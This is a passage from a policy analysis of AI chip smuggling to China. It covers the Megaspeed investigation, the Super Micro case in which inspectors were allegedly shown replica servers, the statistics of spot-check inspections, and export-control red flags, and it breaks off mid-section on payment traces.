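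High and low values of *h* will become easier to tell apart over time. Industry sources told Allen that large-scale smuggling of H100s was under way by early 2024. If *h* is 70 per cent, half of the schemes that began in January 2024 would have come under suspicion by about August of that year. If *h* is 25 per cent, it would have taken until around June 2026 for half to come under suspicion, and charges would take longer still. Many schemes from the first big wave could therefore have attracted suspicion already and still be absent from the public record.

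## Megaspeed, a cloud company under suspicion since 2024

In 2024, US officials began looking at Megaspeed International, a cloud company in Singapore, about a year before the press reported their inquiry in October 2025. Of the known cases, it is the closest to the 2023 cloud scenario, because it rents out real chips in real data centres and bought them in enormous numbers. Prosecutors now allege that other people smuggled Nvidia servers into China on its behalf. They have not charged Megaspeed, which denies breaking the law.

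Most of what outsiders know about Megaspeed's purchases comes from two press investigations. The New York Times' *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales* (2025) drew on shipping records, site visits and more than 30 interviews. Bloomberg published the other in December 2025, and Thairath Online's *Who is Megaspeed?* (2025) summarises it. The official dates come from the US Department of Justice's *JOINT STATEMENT FROM DEPARTMENT OF COMMERCE AND DEPARTMENT OF JUSTICE* (2026), a rare public account of an open investigation.

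| Date | Event | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| About March 2023 | 7Road, a Chinese gaming company, sells the Singapore subsidiary that becomes Megaspeed | Press |
| November 2023 | A Singaporean's company buys Megaspeed, and four days later Nvidia makes it a cloud partner | Press |
| Late June 2024 | Large deliveries to its Malaysian subsidiary begin | Trade records |
| 2024, month not given | The Commerce Department opens an inquiry | Official statement |
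| September 2024 | A BIS official visits Megaspeed's data centre in Malaysia | Press, unnamed sources |
| Late February 2025 | Super Micro puts a compliance hold on Megaspeed | Indictment |
| May 2025 | Commerce asks Nvidia for records of sales to Megaspeed | Official statement |
| June 2025 | Nvidia bars sales to Megaspeed; BIS and Singaporean officials carry out an end-use check | Official statement |
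| Late July 2025 | Recorded deliveries have stopped | Trade records |
| August 2025 | Nvidia's general counsel contacts Commerce investigators | Press, unnamed official |
| Later in 2025 | Commerce pauses its work and the Justice Department takes over | Press, unnamed sources |
| November 2026 | Committees in Congress demand answers, and the two departments confirm the investigation | Official letters and statement |
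| December 8, 2026 | Prosecutors unseal charges that mention Megaspeed | Indictment |

### A new company with $5.7 million in the bank

7Road's owners include the Chinese central government and several local governments, according to The New York Times. Its Singapore subsidiary went first to a British Virgin Islands company controlled by Alice Huang, who ran Megaspeed, and then to a shell company owned by a Singaporean, Tan Yong Pong. The second sale was in November 2023, the month that the US rule on buyers with Chinese parent companies took effect, but no public evidence shows that the rule prompted it.

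Under that rule, Megaspeed's later purchases would have been illegal without a licence if it still had a Chinese parent or headquarters. Investigators therefore need to establish not only whether chips went to China but also whether the company is really Singaporean, which counting servers cannot show. Nvidia's compliance team concluded that a company based outside China wholly owned and operated Megaspeed, and that it had no Chinese shareholders. C4ADS found a network of ultimate owners who may have ties to China. Tan lived in Shanghai, and a human resources manager told The New York Times that most of the directors were based in China.

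Megaspeed had $5.7 million in cash at the end of 2023. By November 2025, according to Malaysian and Indonesian customs data, it had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs worth $4.6 billion, about 800 times that amount. It has not explained where the money came from. A young cloud company can borrow against a long contract with a big customer. Megaspeed did rent chips to Alibaba, the Chinese technology group, but nobody has published such a contract.

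The shipping records show that Aivres, a Californian company, sold Megaspeed most of the chips that The New York Times traced. Aivres's parent is Inspur, a Chinese server maker that the United States had put on its Entity List, which names organisations that exporters may not supply without a licence. Legal experts told the newspaper that Aivres could still buy Nvidia chips freely because it was an American company. One of the first shipments, on June 27, 2024, contained $25.4 million worth of servers with H800 chips, Nvidia's former model for China. The choice of model may only mean that Aivres had leftover stock to sell.

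### 50,000 chips that may not be missing

Nvidia's staff visited Megaspeed's sites during 2025 and listed servers and racks equivalent to about 86,000 GPUs. That leaves 50,000 of the 136,000 imported GPUs, or 37 per cent, unlisted. Epoch AI values these at about $1.7 billion.

Diversion could explain the gap, but so could several other things:

- Some chips may have been in warehouses that Nvidia had not yet visited, as its later claim to have found substantially all of them suggests.
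- The customs data run to November 2025, so they may include chips that arrived after Nvidia's count.
- Servers that Megaspeed moved from Malaysia to Indonesia, or sent away for repair and brought back, could appear in the import data twice.
- Megaspeed may have sold some machines to other companies in the region, which could be lawful.
- Both totals involve converting servers and racks into GPUs, and the people who did so may have used different rules.

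Crypto News Navigator, which also retells the Bloomberg investigation, adds a detail that makes the 50,000 figure harder to trust. More than half of the imported chips belonged to Nvidia's newer Blackwell line, but Nvidia's visitors saw only a few thousand Blackwell chips. If "a few thousand" means about 5,000, the figures look like this:

| | Imported | Counted by Nvidia | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
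| Blackwell chips | More than 68,000 | About 5,000 | More than 63,000 short |
| Older chips | Fewer than 68,000 | About 81,000 | At least 13,000 too many |
| All chips | 136,000 | 86,000 | 50,000 short |

Megaspeed cannot have held 13,000 more older chips than it ever acquired, so either the customs data missed some shipments or the two counts come from different visits. If the data missed shipments, the overall gap of 50,000 understates how many Blackwells Nvidia had yet to see. If the counts come from different visits, the subtraction mixes figures from different dates, so its result is not meaningful.

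Even a perfect count would cover only the chips that Megaspeed imported itself. Prosecutors have now made allegations about servers that other companies ordered for Megaspeed, and those servers would not appear in its import records. Nvidia's claim that it has found nearly all of Megaspeed's chips could therefore be true even if chips meant for Megaspeed's customers went to China, as prosecutors allege.

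### What Nvidia was told

The BIS official who visited in September 2024 was investigating suspicions about how much Megaspeed was buying. Three people familiar with the visit told The New York Times that Nvidia hardware was still in boxes. This worried officials because some companies show their chips to an inspector and then ship them elsewhere. The boxes could also mean that the data centre was waiting for power or cooling. Officials suspected that some chips had gone to China, but had no conclusive evidence.

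According to the same three people, the officials then passed their concerns to Singapore, Malaysia and Nvidia. The government's timeline mentions neither the visit nor the warning. The first dated step it lists after the inquiry opened is a May 2025 request for Nvidia's sales records. That was eight months after the visit, and a new administration had taken office in between.

Nvidia says it never received an "is informed" letter about Megaspeed. Gregory Meeks, the senior House Democrat on foreign affairs, asked why the administration "did not tell Nvidia about its national security concerns", Gioino reports. The accounts can be reconciled if officials spoke to Nvidia informally but sent nothing in writing. In that case, Nvidia had a warning but was free to decide how to respond.

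Nvidia relied on its own checks. In October 2025 a spokesman said that Nvidia had visited Megaspeed's sites several times, including that week, and had found no diversion. He called Megaspeed "a small commercial cloud", although it had bought about $2 billion worth of hardware in a year. Nvidia also confirmed that Megaspeed had not placed an order for months but did not explain why. Nvidia later said that it had barred all sales and shipments to Megaspeed in June 2025.

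In a House interview on December 1, 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, could not recall or did not know what checks Nvidia had made on Megaspeed, how many chips it had sold the company, or why it had stopped, according to the Republican majority's summary. In his prepared statement, he said that, to the best of his knowledge, Megaspeed had not diverted chips to China. That week, Nvidia told the US securities regulator that its quarterly report would be late because it was examining possible export control violations, according to The Straits Times' *US alleges Chinese CEO worked with S’pore-based Megaspeed to divert Nvidia technology* (2026).

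Huang has also acknowledged an affair with Alice Huang, who is not related to him. This matters for oversight because, without licence applications, the government relied heavily on Nvidia to vet Megaspeed, and the heads of the two companies had a personal tie. The Justice Department says it has no evidence that he broke the law, as Scribner reports in *DOJ alleges new Megaspeed ties to Nvidia chip smuggling scheme* (2026).

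### From Commerce to Justice

In August 2025, two months after the end-use check, Nvidia contacted the Commerce Department's investigators directly and asked to meet one of them. A Commerce official told Reuters that Nvidia said it had permission from Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS (AsiaOne, *Democrats open probe into Nvidia influence on US Megaspeed investigation*, 2026). Public Trust Tracker's collection of press reports, *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026), adds that Nvidia's general counsel sent the messages and that the staff declined to meet. They forwarded the emails, and within hours Kessler told them to handle the case "strictly by the book".

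Companies often talk to the agency that regulates them, and Nvidia says it consults officials to answer questions and ask for guidance. But investigators might feel pressure when a company tells them that their boss has approved the contact. According to the public evidence, the investigators refused the meeting and Kessler backed them. BIS says it follows the rules in all its enforcement.

The two departments say only that Justice took the lead in the criminal investigation after the June check. Unnamed sources say that Justice asked Commerce to pause its own work. Prosecutors may have good reasons for such a request, since a regulator's questions can warn a suspect. But a pause also keeps the agency that can cut off supplies fastest from doing so.

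Singapore's government asked Washington for assistance in September 2025 and says it received "limited information or assistance". The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026) reports that Singaporean police found no offence but warned Alice Huang and barred her from returning to the country, while investigations continued. Megaspeed's landlord, Bridge Data Centres, acted before any prosecutor did. Free Malaysia Today's *Bain Capital’s data centre unit cuts ties with Nvidia buyer* (2026) reports that it replaced Megaspeed with another cloud provider at a site in Malaysia in April 2026. It is unclear what happened to the machines there.

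Congress was slower to respond. Senator Cotton's office raised the case with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick soon after the press investigation in October 2025, but committees did not begin to press hard until November 2026. On November 4, the Republican chairs of three House committees asked Huang for a closed briefing. On November 19, Meeks and another House Democrat asked Lutnick whether his department had allowed Nvidia to interfere with enforcement. When asked about Lutnick's role, President Trump said, "He might have delayed it."

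### Orders in other companies' names

The December 8 charges add Shuwei Shao, who owns a Chinese electronics company, to the Super Micro case. In March, prosecutors had charged Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of the server maker; Ruei-Tsang Chang, a former sales manager; and Ting-Wei Sun, a broker. Prosecutors allege that Shao paid for Nvidia servers for Megaspeed and its customers, arranged their shipment to China, and used his companies to hide who the orders were for.

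Super Micro had stopped dealing with Megaspeed by then. Inquisitr's *US charges Chinese executive Shuwei Shao with conspiring to send Nvidia servers* (2026) describes the alleged sequence, based on the indictment and an Associated Press report. Prosecutors say that after the compliance hold of late February 2025, Sun told Liaw that Megaspeed could not buy directly because it would fail Super Micro's customer checks. Liaw then allegedly asked Sun to order more than 1,000 servers for Shao through a Japanese company, and wrote that Megaspeed was the real buyer. In July, a month after Nvidia had barred Megaspeed, Liaw allegedly urged Shao to order another 256 servers.

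If each server held eight GPUs, the first order would have included more than 8,000 chips. It is unclear how many of these servers Super Micro delivered, how many reached China, or how much of the $2.5 billion in the wider case prosecutors connect to Megaspeed. In April, Epoch AI judged that Megaspeed and the main buyer in the original charges were different companies with different suppliers. That may still be true, because the new allegations concern orders that Shao placed on Megaspeed's behalf.

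*Chinese CEO Working on Behalf of Megaspeed Diverted Nvidia Chips to China* (2026), an Associated Press report published by Broadband Breakfast, calls the charge the administration's "most definitive allegation to date" about Megaspeed. *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (The Korea Times, 2026) quotes the US attorney in Manhattan as saying the defendants had diverted servers "on behalf of, among others, Megaspeed and its customers".

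Sun pleaded guilty in October to conspiring to violate the export laws. Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and Chang and Shao are fugitives. Super Micro, which is not charged, blames "three rogue individuals" for evading its checks. Megaspeed did not immediately comment on the new charges, but said in November that its business was "legitimate and lawful" and that it was holding an internal inquiry. Nvidia says it is cooperating with the government.

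### Against the 2023 scenario

| Feature | Imagined front | Megaspeed |
|---|---|---|
| Real services | A working data centre | Data centres in Malaysia and Indonesia, with Alibaba among the customers |
| Purchases | In bulk, from Nvidia or a server maker | Mostly from a server maker; prosecutors allege further orders through other companies |
| Size | 8,000 chips a year | About 96,000 a year, if nearly all arrived between June 2024 and November 2025 |
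| Share sent to China | 80 per cent | Unknown |
| What drew notice | Nothing obvious | The volume of purchases |

The first two rows match well. Grunewald and Aird were right that a little-known cloud start-up could buy thousands of advanced chips without the seller refusing, and that its lawful rental business would make the purchases look reasonable. Nvidia told The New York Times that Megaspeed had raised no red flags. Aaron Bartnick, a technology security official in the Biden administration, said the company had raised many, including its ownership claims and possible ties to sanctioned companies.

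The value for the fourth row is unknown. If all 50,000 chips in the original gap had gone to China, they would make up 37 per cent of Megaspeed's own imports, less than half the share the scenario assumes. If Nvidia's later count is right, the share is close to zero. Neither figure includes anything that other companies bought for Megaspeed.

Megaspeed differs most from the imagined front in size. It bought chips about 12 times as fast, and this seems to be how it was noticed. The September 2024 visit was about how much Megaspeed was buying, and the government says it found suspicious activity through "proactive monitoring" of possible diversion. Tom's Hardware's *Former Chinese gaming company with China govt ties accused of smuggling* reports that officials also noticed Megaspeed had imported more chips than its known data centres could hold.

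### Suspected within months, still buying a year later

Officials noticed Megaspeed quickly. The first large deliveries that reporters traced arrived in late June 2024, and BIS was at the data centre by September. If any of those chips were diverted, officials took about three months to notice. Megaspeed may have received chips elsewhere before June, but by September it had been separate from 7Road for only about 18 months, so officials could not have taken much longer than that.

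Stopping the supply took longer. Nvidia barred Megaspeed nine months after the BIS visit, and recorded deliveries to the Malaysian subsidiary had ended about a month after that. Crypto News Navigator mentions another batch of Blackwell chips that apparently arrived in November 2025, 14 months after the visit. Nobody has proved that Megaspeed's own chips went to China, so these intervals show how long it took to cut off a suspected buyer, not a confirmed smuggling scheme.

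More than half of the 136,000 chips were Blackwells, which Nvidia began shipping in volume only in the last months of 2024. Megaspeed therefore received most of its chips after a US official had toured its data centre and left worried.

These dates fit the view that suspicion comes early and action comes late better than they fit the other two views. BIS could have sent Nvidia an "is informed" letter after the first visit, but by Nvidia's account it never did. But the case looks clearer in hindsight than it did in 2024. Officials may have had similar doubts about dozens of buyers that turned out to be honest, and BIS has not published how many such visits turn up no problems.

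The argument from size was half right about Megaspeed. The company attracted attention because of the volume of chips recorded on paper, not the weight of its racks. Visits did not settle the matter, although David Sacks expected them to. BIS visited in 2024 and again in 2025, and Nvidia visited several times, but the two still have not publicly agreed on what Megaspeed did.

For the 2023 expert, Megaspeed is a poor example of a scheme that stays hidden for years, but it is also weak evidence against one because it was so conspicuous. The Office of Senator Cotton put its purchases at nearly 2 per cent of Nvidia's worldwide data centre sales, compared with about 0.2 per cent for the imagined front company. A smuggler running a company a tenth of the size would have given BIS much less to notice.

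The alleged orders through Shao are closer to what the expert described, because they were smaller and did not carry Megaspeed's name. The Justice Department says that by December 2026 it had been investigating the conduct in that case for more than a year, so it was suspicious by late 2025 at the latest. If the orders began soon after the hold in February, they may have gone unnoticed for up to nine months, while BIS was already investigating the company they were meant for.

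## What inspections can and cannot show

Repeated visits did not settle what Megaspeed had done, partly because a visitor can confirm so little. A visitor can confirm that particular machines were in a room on a given day. Showing that they are the machines the buyer ordered, or that they will still be there next month, takes much more work.

### How an end-use check works

In a pre-licence check, an officer visits the buyer before BIS decides on a licence application, to find out whether it is a real company with a plausible use for the goods. In a post-shipment verification, an officer visits after delivery to see whether the goods arrived and are still there. BIS could rarely make pre-licence checks on Southeast Asian cloud companies before November 2026, because their sellers did not have to apply for a licence.

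Requests for inspections come from Washington, where a licensing officer, analyst or special agent picks out a transaction. One of BIS's few export control officers abroad then makes the visit. If none is available, embassy staff may go instead, or agents may fly in from the United States. *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (Gerut, 2026) reports that Congress has recently provided for new officers in Taiwan and Finland.

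How much notice the buyer gets depends on the country. In some countries the officer can call the company and agree on a date, but in others the embassy has to go through the host government first. China is among the strictest. Under an understanding reached in 2004, its commerce ministry arranges each visit and sends its own officials along. Almost everywhere, the company learns the date in advance, because the officer has no right to enter without its permission.

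On site, the officer checks the model, the quantity and any serial numbers listed in the shipping papers against the goods. He asks how the company uses the goods and whether it has sold any. For many controlled products these checks are enough, and he does not need to switch anything on.

The host government can refuse or postpone a BIS officer's visit, insist on sending its own people, or keep the officer out of part of a site. The company can also turn the officer away. BIS responds by threatening the company's supplies. Under a policy announced in October 2022, if a government blocks a check for 60 days, BIS starts the process of adding the company to its Unverified List, which requires exporters to take extra steps before shipping to it. After another 60 days of obstruction, BIS moves to put the company on the Entity List. The full penalty therefore takes about four months, and smugglers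 who work fast can move many chips in that time.

### The Super Micro case

The case over Super Micro's servers is the best public test of inspections, because the charges describe visits to the same buyer by the seller's auditors and a government inspector. The buyer was the Southeast Asian company that allegedly bought $2.5 billion worth of servers. According to the Justice Department, the defendants set up non-working replicas for the visitors to see in place of servers that had already been shipped to China.

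The indictment does not name the buyer. Bloomberg's *US learnt to suspect Nvidia chips were smuggled to Alibaba via Thailand* (2026) identified it as OBON, a Bangkok company, citing people familiar with the matter. US authorities had not publicly accused OBON of wrongdoing when the article appeared, and Bloomberg's reporters could not reach the company for comment.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| October 2024 | Super Micro audits the buyer and temporarily pauses shipments |
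| April 2025 | Super Micro pauses shipments again, but soon lifts the hold |
| Late April to mid-May 2025 | At least $510 million worth of servers allegedly goes to China |
| August 2025 | Super Micro's audit records 2,107 servers |
| Several days later | BIS requests a hold on all shipments to the buyer |
| December 2025 | A Commerce Department inspector visits |
| March 2026 | Prosecutors unseal the charges |

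Super Micro's own staff had doubts early. According to Bloomberg, revenue from the buyer rose rapidly to nearly $100 million in the quarter to June 2024, which prompted the October audit, about ten months before BIS's first known action. The second hold, in April 2025, came just before or during the weeks when the $510 million worth of servers allegedly went to China. *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), a summary of the indictment, describes how co-founder Wally Liaw and Taiwan manager Steven Chang allegedly worked to get the holds removed, and how Chang allegedly helped produce false leases that made the buyer appear to have enough data centre space for everything it was ordering.

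A seller's doubts do not count as official suspicion, and nothing public shows whether Super Micro told BIS about its concerns in 2024. *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (Freifeld, 2026) dates the start of the scheme to around 2024, while *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China* (China Economic Review, 2026) dates it to around October 2023. The scheme therefore went officially unnoticed for at most 22 months, from the earlier date to the BIS hold in August 2025.

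#### What exposed it

Nobody has said publicly why BIS asked for the hold. The request came days after the August audit, so officials may have learned something about the audit, but they may also have been watching the buyer already. BIS cut off the supply about four months before the Commerce inspector's visit, even though the seller's auditors had just recorded more than 2,000 servers. The hold was still in place when prosecutors filed the March indictment, so the December check evidently did not clear the buyer.

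Counting machines in a warehouse would not have produced the surveillance footage and encrypted messages in this case. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) reports that the footage, recorded on December 18, 2025, the day before the Commerce inspection, shows the broker Willy Sun and others preparing replicas. It is unclear who owned the cameras or when investigators obtained the footage. Prosecutors say the messages discussed how many servers to order and where in China to send them.

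The December visit may still have helped the prosecution, whether or not the inspector recognized the replicas as fakes. Someone who believes he runs an honest business has no reason to prepare a warehouse this way, so the footage is evidence of what the accused knew.

David Rybicki, a lawyer who defends companies in such cases, told Gerut that most export investigations take years to develop. In this one, about seven months passed between the hold and the charges.

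#### What the visitors did not verify

If the replicas did not work, an auditor could have exposed them by asking to see a few servers running. The audit also counted too few servers to account for the buyer's $2.5 billion in purchases. At roughly $280,000 each, the price Earthmade's owner allegedly paid, 2,107 servers would be worth about $590 million, less than a quarter of that total. Even if newer models cost $500,000 each, they would be worth about $1.05 billion. The audit may have covered only certain orders or one of several sites, but an auditor who started from the sales ledger would have had to ask where the other servers were.

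The Commerce inspector could also have tested the leases, perhaps by calling the landlord. He does not seem to have established who was answering his questions either. According to EconoTimes, prosecutors allege that one of the people answering was Sun, pretending to work for the buyer's law firm.

#### Where the case stands

Sun pleaded guilty on October 8, 2026, according to the court docket that Freifeld cites. EconoTimes dates his plea agreement to November 12. He admitted four conspiracies: to violate export controls, to smuggle goods, to defraud the United States and to obstruct justice. The obstruction charge was not in the March indictment. His plea admits part of the prosecutors' account, but the admission applies only to him.

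Liaw, who has pleaded not guilty, is due in court on May 3, 2027. Chang and Shuwei Shao, who was added as a defendant in December, remain at large. Sun's agreement requires him to provide information and testimony if prosecutors ask, and his sentencing is set for September 8, 2027. Super Micro's independent directors have opened their own investigation. A trial might show when BIS first became suspicious.

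### The arithmetic of spot checks

An inspector does not have to examine every machine. Suppose that a fraction *f* of the units on the seller's list is missing. The inspector picks *n* serial numbers from the list at random and asks to see each unit. Each pick has a chance of 1 − *f* of landing on a unit that is there, so the chance that all *n* are there is about (1 − *f*)^*n*. The chance of finding at least one gap is therefore about

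1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*

With 20 checks, the inspector has an 88 per cent chance of catching a 10 per cent shortfall and a 64 per cent chance of catching a 5 per cent shortfall.

| Share missing | 5 checks | 20 checks | 60 checks | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 18% | 45% | 299 |
| 5% | 23% | 64% | 95% | 59 |
| 10% | 41% | 88% | 99.8% | 29 |
| 80% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 2 |

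The formula slightly understates the inspector's chances because it assumes the same unit can be picked twice. If ten units out of 100 are missing, the exact chance of finding a gap with 20 checks is just over 90 per cent. At a site with thousands of units, the difference is negligible. If the same share of chips is missing, 20 checks are about as likely to find a gap in a hall of 50,000 chips as in one of 1,000.

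By these numbers, a random inspection would probably expose the cloud front that Grunewald and Aird imagined. It sends 80 per cent of its chips to China, so an inspector who asked to see two units at random would find at least one missing 96 per cent of the time. A company that diverted only 1 per cent of its chips would be much harder to catch, but it would also supply very few. A discrepancy does not prove smuggling, as the Megaspeed counts showed, but the company has to explain where a particular machine went.

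The inspector has to choose which machines to check from the seller's list. If he picks machines at random on site, he will see only those that are present and learn nothing about those that are missing.

Choosing the units at random matters just as much. A host who decides which units the inspector sees will choose ones that are there, so the inspector has no chance of finding a gap, however many units they examine. If the host chooses 15 of the 20 units and the other five are chosen at random, the inspector's chance of catching a 10 per cent shortfall falls from 88 to 41 per cent.

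The formula also assumes that the inspector can tell a real unit from a substitute. Suppose that a replica stands in for every missing unit, and let *d* be the chance that a check recognises a replica. The chance of exposing at least one becomes

1 − (1 − *fd*)^*n*

If an inspector only reads labels, *d* may be close to zero, and extra checks then add almost nothing. An audit could therefore record 2,107 servers and still establish very little about where the real ones were. If every unit is a replica and the inspector has a crude test that detects one replica in ten, testing twenty units would expose the deception 88 per cent of the time.

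That last figure is optimistic, because replicas built the same way will tend to pass or fail the same test together. Once one has passed, repeating the test on 19 more may reveal very little, and the inspector would do better to try a different test.

### What a sound inspection needs

The Super Micro case suggests, first, that inspections should include a functional test of the chip's identity. The simplest test is to switch the server on and check whether it performs like the model on the invoice. Nvidia's H100 and its successors also each hold a unique cryptographic key, which lets the chip answer a challenge in a way that the manufacturer can verify. Companies could also run these checks remotely, but an on-site inspector can make sure that the answer comes from the machine being inspected.

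Testing servers during visits would make the visits slower and less welcome. A server in a box needs power and cooling before anyone can test it. In a busy data centre, the test may interrupt a customer's work, and customers may worry about what the inspector can see. Similar objections came up in nuclear arms control, where governments accepted comparable intrusions, Baker (2023) argues in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*. He also argues that secure ways of inspecting AI chips could answer much of the concern about secrecy. His rough calculations suggest that inspecting the data centres used for the most computing-intensive AI development would cost about the same as the nuclear inspections governments already accept, or less.

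The inspector should arrive with the seller's list and choose the sample on the spot. Notice should be short, because the camera footage suggests that people at the warehouse knew about the December inspection at least a day ahead. But BIS officers cannot visit a building in Bangkok without prior agreement. The licence or the seller's contract therefore has to establish the right to short-notice visits before delivery, while the buyer still has a reason to agree.

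Inspectors also need to be independent of the sale. *AI Chip Smuggling* (Kozlowskyj, 2026) identifies the system's reliance on auditors to confirm end-user certificates as a weak point. Super Micro's audit is an example. The alleged front company brought in one of every 20 dollars that Super Micro earned from 2024 to 2025, according to The Wire China's *Inside Job* (2026). Quartz (2026) reports that the indictment alleges the buyer paid for one auditor's entertainment during the August visit, and that a defendant steered the audit towards a reviewer he considered amenable. Even an honest auditor is badly placed to look for problems if finding one would lose his employer a large customer. Government inspectors do not depend on the sale, but they are scarce. An outside firm could do the work if neither the buyer nor the seller chose it.

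Finally, inspectors have to return, because a single visit cannot rule out that hardware will be moved afterward. In 2024, officials worried that Megaspeed might ship its boxed hardware elsewhere after they left. Inspectors who record serial numbers can ask to see the same units on the next visit, and can notice if a unit appears at two sites.

The frequency of visits also limits how long a scheme can expect to last. Suppose that inspectors come every *m* months, and that each visit has a chance *q* of exposing a scheme under way. A scheme that starts at a random moment waits half an interval, on average, for the first visit. It then survives an average of 1/*q* − 1 further intervals. The average time before a visit exposes it is therefore

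*m* × (1/*q* − ½)

| Chance that a visit exposes the scheme | Visits every 12 months | Visits every 6 months |
|---|---|---|
| 96% | 6.5 months | 3.3 months |
| 64% | 13 months | 6.4 months |
| 10% | 114 months | 57 months |

The top row is for two well-chosen checks at a front that has already sent away 80 per cent of its chips. A real front would take time to reach that share, so it might last somewhat longer. The bottom row is for visits that are easy to pass. Yearly inspections of that kind would take an average of nine and a half years to expose the scheme, unless a tip or something else exposed it sooner. The 2023 expert's judgement is therefore quite believable for a company that gets weak inspections or none, but hard to believe for one that gets a sound inspection every year.

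### The nuclear precedent

Nuclear inspectors have worked on these problems for decades. Governments that have given up nuclear weapons declare how much nuclear material they hold and where. Baker explains that inspectors regularly check those declarations by taking measurements on site, using surveillance and examining the building's layout. They take measurements because a container's label is poor evidence of what is inside. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which carries out these inspections, also uses statistical sampling and makes some random visits on short notice.

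Baker finds that the strongest of these inspection systems has had no known major failures, although it has faced at most a few known attempts at serious violations. Its predecessor focused on sites that governments had declared and repeatedly missed secret ones, and Iraq came close to building nuclear weapons despite it. Later agreements made it easier for inspectors to visit suspect sites, often after tips from intelligence agencies.

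Chips are easier to track than nuclear material in one respect. Very few companies design advanced chips, and sellers can record each serial number, so if a chip goes to a hidden data centre in China, some buyer should be unable to account for it. Nuclear inspectors cannot rely on such records, because a government may produce material that it never declares. But a chip inspector can discover that a chip is missing only by visiting the company that ordered it, so BIS has to know which company that is.

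## Warning signs in orders, payments, power use and resale markets

To choose which companies to inspect, BIS needs warning signs that it can detect without a site visit. Signs of a diversion scheme should appear in the records of sellers, banks, landlords and customs agencies. Many of the same signs also appear in the records of honest companies that are new and growing fast, and a sign is less useful the more often honest buyers show it.

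| Sign | Who holds the data | How BIS can get it | Would it expose a shell company? | Would it expose a cloud front? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New company, hidden owners or unrelated business | Company registries, sellers | Mostly public, except for offshore owners | Often | Rarely |
| Payments from China | Banks, sellers | Through the Treasury for US banks; on demand from American sellers | Often | Rarely |
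| Order too large for the buyer's site | Sellers, landlords | On demand from American sellers; landlords abroad must cooperate | Often | Only if it rents too little space |
| Low electricity use | Utilities, landlords | With the host government's help, or as a licence condition | Yes, though simpler signs come first | Yes, if most of its chips have gone |
| More chips imported than installed | Customs agencies, the buyer | Imports from filings and data vendors; installed chips from a visit or the buyer's own reports | Yes | Yes |
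| Few repair requests | Nvidia, server makers | On demand from American companies | No, it buys too few chips | Yes, if most of its chips have gone |
| Chips on sale in China | Online marketplaces | Public | Not by itself | Not by itself |
| Tips | Staff, rivals, journalists | When someone comes forward | Yes | Yes |

"On demand" means that BIS can issue an administrative subpoena, which Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem* describes as common in these investigations. A subpoena has little force against a landlord in Johor, so BIS can learn what a company bought more easily than what it did with the goods.

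### What BIS tells sellers to look for

BIS set out its main list of red flags for AI chips in *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (May 13, 2025). Seven of the eleven red flags concern the buyer's identity and location. They include a home address, a virtual office, a website that differs between its English and other versions, and a freight company named as the final recipient. Two concern the buyer's purchasing history. The other two are a data centre operator that cannot confirm it has the power, cooling and space to run the chips, and a cloud company that cannot confirm that its users are not headquartered in China.

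An exporter that sees a red flag must ask questions. It may not "self-blind" by avoiding the answers, according to Avellar and Grunewald (2026) in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*. When a company ignores red flags, BIS can fine it without proving that it knew of a violation, but BIS is reportedly reluctant to do so. Grunewald and Fist report that in December 2024 the majority staff of a Senate subcommittee recommended that BIS charge such companies with knowing violations.

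The two flags about purchasing history are too broad to help much. One applies to any customer that received no advanced chips before October 2022, and the other to any customer that did but has received many more since. Together they cover almost everyone who has entered or expanded in AI since the boom began. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, only weeks after the first chip controls, so honest start-ups and smugglers' companies tend to have been founded around the same time.

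None of the eleven flags concerns where a buyer's money comes from, so Megaspeed's purchases, worth hundreds of times its cash, would not have matched any of them for that reason. BIS's older, general list of red flags, which still applies, covers customers who offer cash for something very expensive or who decline routine installation, training or maintenance.

### Age, owners and line of business

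ALX Solutions is the clearest example of a company whose records showed warning signs. Morrison Foerster points out that it was founded 20 days after BIS began requiring licences for the chips it allegedly exported. According to the complaint, ALX named freight forwarders as the final recipients and sold to companies with no apparent history of using such goods. It also failed a BIS end-use check in Singapore. BIS had therefore selected at least one of its transactions for checking before the arrests, though it is unclear when, and some end-use checks are routine.

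Janford Realtor was named like a property company and, prosecutors say, had no legitimate role in the chip industry. A seller could have found that out in minutes. Shell companies often fail such checks because their organisers want them to be cheap and quick to replace.

Avellar and Grunewald rate comparing a customer's declared use with its line of business as low in effectiveness, because a sophisticated smuggler could set up or buy a company whose business would justify a large order. A front company operating as a cloud provider would pass this check, since cloud providers have an obvious reason to buy AI chips.

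Ownership is a better sign, partly because it can settle whether a sale needed a licence. Sellers already collect the names of owners and directors, but mostly from the customer. Avellar and Grunewald propose that sellers also use commercial services that search corporate filings for links to restricted companies, at least for high-risk orders. These services can miss links when their data is incomplete, and offshore registries may reveal nothing about ownership. Honest investors also use offshore holding companies for tax and legal convenience, so the presence of one is not evidence of smuggling.

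Reporters have found links between companies that a compliance officer would miss by checking only formal ownership records. Court documents name Fortune Global, a Hong Kong logistics company, as the buyer behind the second Hao Global order. Its registered owner is one individual. The Wire China traced its website registration to an email address from Shengda, a logistics company in Shenzhen, and found that one of Fortune Global's suppliers had called it a Shengda subsidiary in regulatory filings. Shengda did not respond to the reporters.

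### Money from China

The same order left a trace in the banking system. On January 15, 2025, Fortune Global, a Hong Kong logistics company, wired $1.5 million to Hao Global, a small Texas firm. Two days later Hao Global's owner paid the same sum to Lenovo, which sells servers, as a deposit on a $55.6 million order. His bank could see both transfers, but Lenovo, which says that the customer falsified its paperwork, would have seen only a deposit from an American buyer.

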